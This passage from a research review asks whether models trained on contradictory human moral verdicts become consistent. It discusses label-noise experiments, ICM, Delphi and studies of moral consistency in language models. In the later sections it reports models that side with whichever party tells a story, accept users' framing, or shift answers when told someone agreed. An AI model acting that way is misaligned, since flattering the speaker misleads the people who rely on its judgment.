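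The researchers mostly tracked the first digit of the answer. By about step 4,000 of training, the model got this digit right on nearly all of the mislabelled sums, even though it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000, this accuracy began to fall and the model started to reproduce the wrong labels. By the end of training, at step 12,000, it reproduced almost all of the wrong labels but still answered new sums almost perfectly.

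The model still contained the correct answer. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can decode a provisional answer from each one. In the second-to-last layer, the decoded digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled sums and matched the wrong label for only about 10%. In the last layer, it matched the wrong label for nearly all of them. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the model produced the rest of the correct answer.

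In a separate task, the model learned to answer questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is, again with some wrong answers in the training data. Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state also made it worse at reproducing the wrong answers, even though a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work out who the mentor is. The memorised exceptions depended on the computation that applies the rule, so it may be difficult to delete the exceptions without damaging the rule.

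Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much noisier labels. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums, with up to 80% of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. At 80%, the networks did poorly on new sums, but that alone doesn't show that they learned only the noise.

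Liu and Lu found the rule inside the networks anyway. In networks that solve this task, each neuron's weights follow a wave across the numbers 0 to 112. The exact solution is known for a simplified network that squares its inputs. Each neuron adds a wave in the first number, a, to a wave in the second number, b, and squaring the sum produces a wave in a + b. The neuron's output weights form a wave in the answer, c, that lines up with this one when c = a + b. Different neurons use waves of different frequencies, which all line up only at the right answer. Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and deleted everything else. The filtered networks got almost all new sums right, even after training with 80% noise.

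Here the pressure claim holds but the settlement claim fails, because the network has formed a compact rule and its answers still contain the contradictions. Recovering the rule required knowing in advance what it looks like. When Liu and Lu tried a method that doesn't assume waves, and kept the neurons with the strongest influence on the output, the improvement was much smaller. Nobody knows what a moral rule would look like in a network's weights, so a developer would have to rely on this less effective kind of method.

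The 80% figure is also less extreme than it sounds, because the wrong labels were spread over 112 possible answers. Each wrong answer had about 0.7% of the labels, while the right one had 20%. With only two options, as in the kidney cases, a network trained on 80% wrong labels would learn the opposite rule.

### Which labels a network fits first

Liu and Lu also report that their networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones at the start of training. This seems to contradict both Arpit and colleagues and Du and colleagues. The order matters to developers who hope to stop training before memorisation begins, because they need the network to learn the rule first.

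Their explanation concerns how many examples go into each update of the parameters. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update adds up the corrections from the entire training set. They measured how much an update reduced the penalty on each group of labels and divided by the size of the group:

progress per noisy label = ⟨gₙ, g꜀ + gₙ⟩ / number of noisy labels

Here gₙ and g꜀ are the combined corrections from the noisy and the clean labels, and the brackets measure how far two corrections point the same way. Early on, the two groups pulled partly against each other, but the update still helped both, and it helped the average noisy label more. Since the same noisy labels contribute to every update, this effect accumulates. In small-batch training, each update uses a different sample, so a correction that helps memorise one batch's errors does little for the next batch. Du and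 colleagues used batches of 2,048 from their 40,000 sums, so only about 100 of the 2,000 wrong answers contributed to each update.

That may be right, but the tasks also differ in a way that could matter as much. A network can roughly guess the first digit of an ordinary sum from the first digits of the two numbers, so it can learn a partial rule almost immediately. In Liu and Lu's task, each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, and only the full rule helps. Their networks fitted the training set long before they did well on new sums, a pattern known as grokking. During the early phase they were probably memorising the clean labels too, in which case no rule helped them learn those labels before the others. Training the same network on the same sums with both batch sizes would separate the two explanations.

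Liu and Lu also checked that the effect occurs outside arithmetic, using MNIST with 5% of the labels corrupted. After the first pass through the data, the network matched 10.9% of the noisy labels and 2.9% of the clean ones. After the second, it matched 6.5% and 46.3%. In full-batch training one pass is a single update, and 10.9% is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Because the reversal had ended by the second pass, it gives little reason to doubt that networks usually learn the pattern in natural images before they memorise errors. Du and colleagues do not claim that this order always holds, and they mention grokking as a known exception.

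### Language models that already know something

All of these networks started from random parameters. A developer who wanted a moral model would more likely fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on a smaller set of verdicts. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested three such models, all small or old by the standards of 2026. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data with some labels reversed. The table shows their percentage accuracy on new, correctly labelled reviews.

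| Model | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Even with 40% of the labels wrong, most are right, so a model that matched frequencies across similar reviews would give the correct answer a probability of about 0.6. Since the researchers always took the model's most likely output, accuracy should have stayed close to the first column. It stayed fairly close at 20% but not at 40%. The accuracies alone can't show whether the models memorised wrong labels in a way that affected their answers on new reviews, or whether a 60 to 40 majority was too small for them to learn the pattern reliably.

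The ranking of the models is not very reliable. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, and on a question-answering task it scored far worse at 30% noise (52.2) than at 40% (73.9). Differences between training runs probably explain some of these results.

The two larger models were fine-tuned with a version of LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which such methods resisted wrong labels better than full fine-tuning, apparently because they have less capacity to memorise them. Its own comparison shows no such benefit. At 40% noise, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% without it. The paper also cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an older language model, handled artificial random errors well but did much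 worse with realistic ones that depend on the content of the item. People's moral inconsistencies probably depend on content too, so results with randomly reversed labels may be too optimistic.

### When a network has to compress

The proposal that a moral model will correct its training verdicts often rests on the assumption that a network must compress them. A small enough network does have to compress its training data. In Liu and Lu's experiments, the smaller networks often gave the correct answer to mislabelled sums, though with less confidence.

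As a network gets larger, its error on new cases first falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the size at which the network can only just fit every label. A plausible reason for the second fall is that a larger network has room to store the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the real pattern. Arpit and colleagues suggested this explanation for their own results. Past the peak, Liu and Lu's larger networks generally did as well or better on new sums, while reproducing every wrong answer in the training set. A network can therefore perform well on new cases without resolving the contradictions in the cases it was trained on.

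Regularisation can make it harder for a network to memorise noisy labels. Liu and Lu used weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, and found that increasing it moved the peak to larger networks, so a network of a given size could no longer store all the noise. Its strength has to suit the network, however. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay stopped one type of network from fitting random labels, but not two others. Arpit and colleagues had more success with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. When they tuned it well, networks memorised less noise without performing worse on real data.

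A developer can also prevent a network from telling two cases apart. Liu and Lu built a network that treats a + b and b + a as the same input, so it could not store different answers for the two orders. With enough weight decay, it ignored the noisy labels and did well on new sums. The equivalent for kidney verdicts is a model that cannot detect which patient was on the left. Two cases that differ only in layout but received opposite verdicts then become the same case with different labels, and the network again matches the frequency of each label.

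When training stops can matter as much as size. In Du and colleagues' addition experiment, the same network trained on the same data answered mislabelled sums correctly at step 4,000 and incorrectly at step 12,000. The researchers could see the change because they knew the true sums. Accuracy on new sums would not have revealed it, since it stayed high throughout. A developer without true answers could still compare how often the model matches the training verdicts with how often it matches held-out verdicts that have the same share of errors. While the model is only applying a rule, the two rates should be about equal, at around 95% in this case. Once it begins to memorise, its match with the training verdicts climbs towards 100%, but its match with the held-out verdicts does not.

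If the developer stops training at that point, the model will have settled many of the contradictions in its labels in favour of the common pattern. It may also miss correct verdicts that are too rare to form a pattern. Du and colleagues cite Feldman, who argues on theoretical grounds that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a model has to memorise some labels to do well, because it cannot distinguish a rare correct label from a mistaken one.

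## Does the consistent answer win because it is correct?

When a network follows the common pattern and ignores a label that doesn't fit, it may do so because the pattern is correct or only because it is regular. Experiments with random wrong answers can't tell these explanations apart, because only the right answers follow a rule. A fair test needs wrong answers that are as regular as the right ones.

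Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this by training small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a right worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem asks for 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one training set, the wrong solutions contain random slips that lead to answers such as 2x + 11. In another, they follow a false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is always 2x + 5.

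To score a model, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem and computed

correct share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, however many wrong answers were possible.

### Random slips and false rules

When the errors were random slips, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability. The figure was almost the same (59.4%) with a second training set, in which each problem had only one solution. When the errors followed the false rule, the right answer got only about half of the probability. Its nine-point advantage therefore depended on the errors being scattered rather than on its being correct.

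Smaller models scored below 50% on the main training set even against random slips, down to 18.6% for one with 3.5 million parameters. These scores don't show that the models favoured errors, because a model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers. At the 3.5-million-parameter size, a model scored only 64.1% even when its training data contained no wrong answers.

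Krestnikov then varied how hard the errors were to predict, using models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. In one condition, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus one of ten offsets, determined by the last digit of one number. For example, if a final 4 meant adding 7, the wrong answer was 7 too high whenever that number ended in 4. In another condition, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determined the wrong answer. This rule was just as strict, but none of the models learned it. The table gives the percentage correct on new problems.

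| What determined the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| The sum of all the numbers | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| No wrong answers in the data | 97.2 | 99.0 |

Errors that followed a strict rule had the same effect as random errors when the models failed to learn the rule. The effect depends on whether a particular model can predict the errors, so a more capable model might learn a pattern in errors that are effectively random to a weaker one.

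With the learnable offsets, the correct share was about 43 to 45% at every size from 418 million parameters up, but this may not reflect a preference for error. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule would have produced. The correct share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, which could mean that it was less sure of the right one. The two training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned the arithmetic equally well.

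When training data mix right solutions with solutions from a single false rule, the model usually favors whichever is more common. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on 40% right and 60% false solutions gave the false answer a higher probability than the right one on 72% of problems. With 20% right and 80% false solutions, the false answer was more probable on 90%. Random errors are easier to outweigh. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different errors for every right solution gave the right answer 36.1% of the probability, although right solutions made up only 20% of the data. The wrong answers together still had most of the probability.

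### Why scoring in pairs exaggerates the effect

A common way to test such models is to check whether the right answer is more probable than one wrong answer. This makes random errors look weaker than they are. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers and the model matches frequencies exactly, giving the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer wins every pair with a share of 50/55, or 91%, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. A single false rule produces only one wrong answer, so the comparison is fair. Scoring in pairs therefore exaggerates the difference between random errors and a false rule. In the 86-million-parameter model, the right answer's share was 77.6% against one wrong answer but 59.0% against all of them together.

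An earlier version of the paper relied on scores of this kind, and Krestnikov has since withdrawn three of its claims:

- The first was that the right answer's advantage grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe. When the number of false rules rose from two to ten, the right answer's win rate in pairs rose from 77.6% to 88.3%, but its correct share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.
- The second was that models favour a consistent false rule over the truth. The false solutions had simply been slightly shorter, which raised their scores.
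- The third was that random errors put the right answer ahead at every model size.

A consistent falsehood doesn't always do as well as the truth. In a separate experiment, the right answer beat a false rule with a single constant at all four model sizes tested, and the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov built this rule differently from the others, and nobody knows which difference explains the result.

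### Whether compression explains it

The paper's title credits compression, which is close to the arithmetic of rules and exceptions. An ideal learner that stores both right and wrong solutions has to record the right rules, the false rules and which false rule each wrong solution follows. With ten false rules and one picked at random each time, this last item takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per wrong solution. The right answer's advantage should therefore grow with the number of false rules, but judging by the correct share, it didn't. Making a single false rule longer didn't increase the advantage either. At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 51.9% against a rule with four constants and 51.3% against one with 64.

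Compression could still explain why random errors lose to correct answers and errors that follow a single rule do not, because a list of random errors has no short description. But the learnable offsets were both easier to predict than random errors and took less space to store, so the experiments can't separate predictability from compression as the explanation. Krestnikov also measured how well a standard file-compression program shrank the right and wrong answers in nine conditions. Larger differences tended to go with higher pair scores, but in four of the nine conditions, scoring in pairs inflates the result. Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation that the experiments did not measure.

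### The same contrast in other models

Errors of this sort are systematic, meaning that the wrong labels follow a learnable rule, such as a shared prejudice. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why they do more damage than random errors. Systematic errors all push a model's parameters the same way, while random errors push them in many directions and partly cancel out. In the paper's experiments, accuracy collapsed under systematic mislabelling but not under random mislabelling.

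Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of random and consistent labelling errors on a model that sorts messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a complaint. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing the same share with the option the model most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, close to the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors. Each figure comes from one training run, and Khan and Misri did not test whether the damage came from the errors agreeing with one another or from the options being easy to confuse.

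Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained classifiers on medical images labelled by another AI model, and compared the effect of that model's mistakes with that of random mistakes at the same rate. It scored the classifiers by area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two collections of images, the labelling model's mistakes lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random ones did, but on a collection of chest X-rays they lowered it by 0.027 to 0.044 less. This may be because a wrong label that names a similar disease still carries some information.

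Both random and non-random errors matter in people's judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much of the literature treats labelling errors as purely random, although some cases are harder and some people less reliable than others, and a person's reliability can change with circumstances.

Scattered errors also explain how a model can outperform everyone it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) attributes this to an implicit majority vote, and demonstrates the effect with a model trained on games by chess players up to a certain skill level. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most likely answer. When it drew answers in proportion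 to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

As Abreu and colleagues point out, this doesn't work when people share misconceptions. Even then, a model can do better than its sources if people speak mostly about subjects they know well, because better-informed answers become more common in the data. In ethics, it is hard to check whether the people who say the most about a question also judge it best.

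### Internal Coherence Maximization

A developer can also seek coherence directly instead of hoping that training will produce it. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, uses a language model to label a set of cases without any human labels. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The first part of the score, called mutual predictability, is

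P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled cases)

where xᵢ is a case and yᵢ is its label. To compute each term, the program puts the other labelled cases into the model's input and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The sum is high when a single concept seems to account for all the labels.

On its own, this score has a trivial solution, which is to give every case the same label. ICM therefore counts contradictions, I(D), using simple rules that the researchers supply. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

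U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

with α usually starting at 50. The number of possible labellings is far too large to check, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few cases, usually eight.
2. It picks another case, or returns to one that already has a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
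4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it accepts the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37% chance of being accepted at the start but only about 0.04% by then, so the program can get out of a bad set of labels early on. The separate repair in the third step is necessary because contradictions have little effect on the score. If a label's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the score falls by 75 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only one or two.

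ICM resembles reflective equilibrium more closely than ordinary training does, because it can revise the labels. But nothing in ICM keeps the labels faithful to a person's initial judgments. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling both claims true is as consistent as labelling both false, so coherence alone can't decide between them. ICM labels both true because the model assigns that combination a higher probability, given what it has learned about harmlessness from text.

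Wen and colleagues then trained language models on the labels ICM produced. The table compares these models' accuracy on new cases, in per cent, with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Other labels | Accuracy with those | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | Answer key | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Answer key | 92.0 | 90.9 |
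| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's choice per case | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | Answer key | 80.5 | 79.7 |

On the last task, human annotators were perfectly consistent but right only 60% of the time. On the third, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted majority opinion better than individuals' labels did, which is different from being right about what is harmless. The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, without human labels. Scored by another Anthropic model, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

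ICM fails if the model doesn't already associate the wanted concept with the task. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This rule is very short, but ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. For ICM to find it, a short rule must also be salient, meaning that the model readily applies it when asked the question.

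Later work casts doubt on how much ICM's search contributes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, repeatedly fed a model's own answers back to it as examples and removed contradictions. This method needs much less compute, and it closed 83–100% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correct ones. When they ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task used information from the answer key, so the result on that task is probably too high.

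The more serious problem is that the most salient concept may not be the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no correct labels for the task, including the substitute for ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

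### What carries over to moral verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On a sample of everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with those of human annotators at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second benchmark, one small model's agreement rose from 65% to 86% for commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% for utilitarian comparisons. These figures, which the paper calls accuracy, measure agreement with people. The second benchmark also excludes ambiguous cases, so its results are weak evidence about contested ones.

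A third test checked whether models affirm human rights for 213 social groups. The same models failed in 4.1% of cases with ICM and 12.0% without it. The expected answer is always that the group has the right, or should have it, so a model that labeled everything "true" would get a perfect score. ICM's consistency rules are meant to prevent this shortcut of giving every case the same label.

Human verdicts are most useful for training a model when people's mistakes are scattered. If five people each err independently on 20% of two-option cases, their majority verdict is wrong in about 6% of cases. If all five share a prejudice and err on the same cases, the majority is still wrong in 20%, and because those verdicts are unanimous, they would contain no contradiction for a model to resolve.

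Even scattered errors cancel out only if they are a minority, because a yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way. If every case appeared once with each verdict, as in Krestnikov's main training set, the wrong verdicts would be the opposite of the right ones and just as regular, so no learner could tell from the labels which were right.

Suppose that most participants in a kidney study mark patients down for being obese. A model can capture this with a single weight, as easily as it captures a preference for patients who would gain more years. The participants may be thinking of surgical risk, or they may simply look down on obese people. Both motives could produce exactly the same verdicts, and a model trained only on these has no way to separate a reason from a prejudice. The prejudice doesn't have to be uniform either. If people apply it only to patients of a certain age, a model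 can learn that condition as well, much as Krestnikov's models learned which offset to add. (Developers could run ICM separately for different groups of people, but each group's shared prejudices would remain.)

Krestnikov checked the solutions with algebra software, so the label "correct" came from outside the training data. With equal numbers of correct and consistently false solutions, swapping the labels "correct" and "false" would leave the result almost unchanged. Ethics has no answer key, so a developer who mixed two consistent moral codes in the same way could find out which one a model ends up following, but not which one is right.

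The model's confidence wouldn't be enough to show that the consistent answer is correct. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, hoping that the methods they tested would give the value judgments intermediate scores. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task was about as confident about the value judgments as about the maths.

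## Are models trained on human moral judgments more consistent than people?

In the larger of the two kidney studies, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time on average. A model could do better by always giving the same answer to a repeated question, yet still rank three options in a cycle. It could also rank everything without cycles but contradict the principles it gives when asked for its reasons. Researchers have tested models for each of these inconsistencies, and doing well on one test is weak evidence of doing well on the others.

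### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model called Delphi to predict people's verdicts on everyday situations. Its training data, the Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans paid to label short descriptions. On new cases, Delphi matched the labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without any examples. When trained on only 0.1% of the data, Delphi still reached 86.9%, which suggests that the underlying model had learned much of what it needed before this training.

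The researchers tried to keep Delphi's answers consistent when cases were reworded. They turned statements into questions, and they paired rules such as "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" with their opposites, which Delphi had to reject. Delphi still contradicted itself. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and torturing a cat in secret as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. Accuracy counts each case separately, so a score of 92.8% doesn't show whether a model contradicts itself on nearly identical cases.

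A model can change its answer when a question is reworded without making a mistake. When asked whether various groups have particular human rights, Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when asked whether they *should* have it. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about the world as it is, so the two wordings may differ in meaning.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding general patterns in many people's judgments. The resemblance is loose because Rawls filtered the judgments first, while the Norm Bank's labels were left as they were. A later version, Delphi+, was even trained on conflicting labels for the same question to allow for different opinions.

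Some critics objected that contradictory judgments cannot produce a consistent moral system. In a later revision of the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that moral philosophers routinely start from contradictory judgments and work towards consistent principles. They added that a moral realist could think of the method as averaging, just as many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out close to the truth. The 2025 paper acknowledges that shared prejudices would not average out and that Delphi completes only half of reflective equilibrium.

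To supply some of the other half, the researchers built Delphi-Hybrid. For each case, it collects Delphi's verdicts on the case, on paraphrases of it and on its parts. It adds verdicts from explicit rules that the researchers based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Then it chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if verdict i is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 0 if both verdicts are kept and 1 otherwise. Dropping a verdict lowers the score by its weight and raises it by one point for each kept verdict it conflicts with. Delphi's verdicts on the whole case and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, so dropping one improves the score only if it conflicts with at least four kept verdicts. Rules and verdicts on parts have a weight of 1, so two conflicts are enough.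 A majority vote among the remaining verdicts gives the final answer.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult cases that users had typed into the public demo, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Accuracy on the difficult cases meant agreement with the majority of five annotators. Any consistency the system gained came from rules and weights that the researchers chose, because training on 1.7 million verdicts had not made Delphi consistent enough.

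### Repeating and rewording the question

Newer models are much more consistent than Delphi was. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 scenarios three times each. The yes-or-no verdict varied between tries on at most seven scenarios, whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

This looks better than the human figure, but the comparison isn't fair because the kidney cases were harder than many of Madur's and people answered them on different days. Some of the stability also comes from how the models were tested. For three of the five, Madur set the temperature, which controls how much randomness affects the output, to zero. At that setting, the program always picks the most likely continuation, so a model with a 55% chance of answering "yes" would look almost as settled as one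 with a 99% chance.

Madur also wrote ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and Madur did not test translations. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Paraphrasing the prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the dog, or its equivalent, first. This suggests that paraphrasing does not bias the models in one direction, but individual answers could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

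Models' verdicts are less stable in hard cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four older models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. A model was more likely to change its verdict on an altered version if its answers to the original had already varied. People's answers to the kidney cases followed a similar pattern.

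In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to layout changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld, because the way those studies presented the options had confounded the results.

### A preference for "no"

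*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. In the first experiment, as described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models gave more altruistic answers than people in the conflicts. In the dilemmas, they recommended inaction more often than people did, a tendency called omission bias.

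A second experiment, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. People's answers stayed relatively stable across the versions, and were more consistent than those of most of the models. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception.

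The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases. The version with only pretraining had neither, nor did a version that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. For this model at least, the biases probably came from the developer's later training. The pretrained version may still have been inconsistent, because even a model that answered at random would have no bias towards "no" but would contradict itself in half of all pairs.

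*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias on a larger set of paired questions. In one question of a pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" to telling the friend and "no" to stopping them, and someone who wants it left alone should answer the other way round. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing, whatever happens to the deer. The table shows how eight models answered 218 such pairs, in per cent.

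| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (12 billion parameters) | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27 billion) | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (70 billion) | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
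| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The smaller Gemma and Llama models chose the same outcome both times in fewer than half of the pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. Within each family, the larger model was more consistent. Omission bias shouldn't be the only measure of consistency, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but often answered "yes" to both questions instead.

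These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model, playing advocates of five ethical theories, reached opposite conclusions. The average rate of answering "no" to both questions was 30% on these scenarios, compared with about 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the full set. In every pair, inaction also corresponds to the word "no", so the test can't separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for that word. And the two answers conflict only if nothing but the outcome matters, so someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it might answer "no" to both on principle.

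### Training for consistency

If later training can make a model less consistent, it can presumably also make one more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) hoped to improve moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic literature, from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners.

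They tested the trained model on benchmarks made by other people. One checks whether the verdict on an ambiguous scenario changes when the two options swap places. Another has each party to a conflict tell the story in turn, and measures whether the model sides with whoever is telling it. The table gives the results in per cent, along with those for the original model prompted with four carefully chosen examples.

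| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

Training halved the effect of option order, but the model was still about as likely as before to agree with both sides of a quarrel, which is a more serious inconsistency. The fables were the only test with clearly correct answers, and the model got slightly worse on them. It did learn to write more decisively, using "must" and "should" more often. The reward favoured those words more than any other stylistic feature measured.

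The results in the last column suggest that order effects are not a matter of moral understanding. Four examples removed most of them without changing the model's parameters, and even randomly chosen examples cut the rate to 4.3%. The chosen examples also had drawbacks. The model accepted the user's framing far more often, and it described 32 of 587 easy scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5.

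The consistency the model gained in giving verdicts didn't carry over to comparing arguments either. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used it to judge other people's arguments, training raised the share of pairs of arguments in which it had no stable favourite from 33.5% to 47.3%. A larger, 31-billion-parameter model without this training had no stable favourite in only 10.7% of pairs.

### A single ranking

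A model could answer every question the same way each time and still have preferences that no ranking can describe. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a ranking could describe the preferences of each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to reply with "A" or "B".

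They then gave each outcome a utility, which is a score for how strongly the model favours it. In their formula, the score of outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

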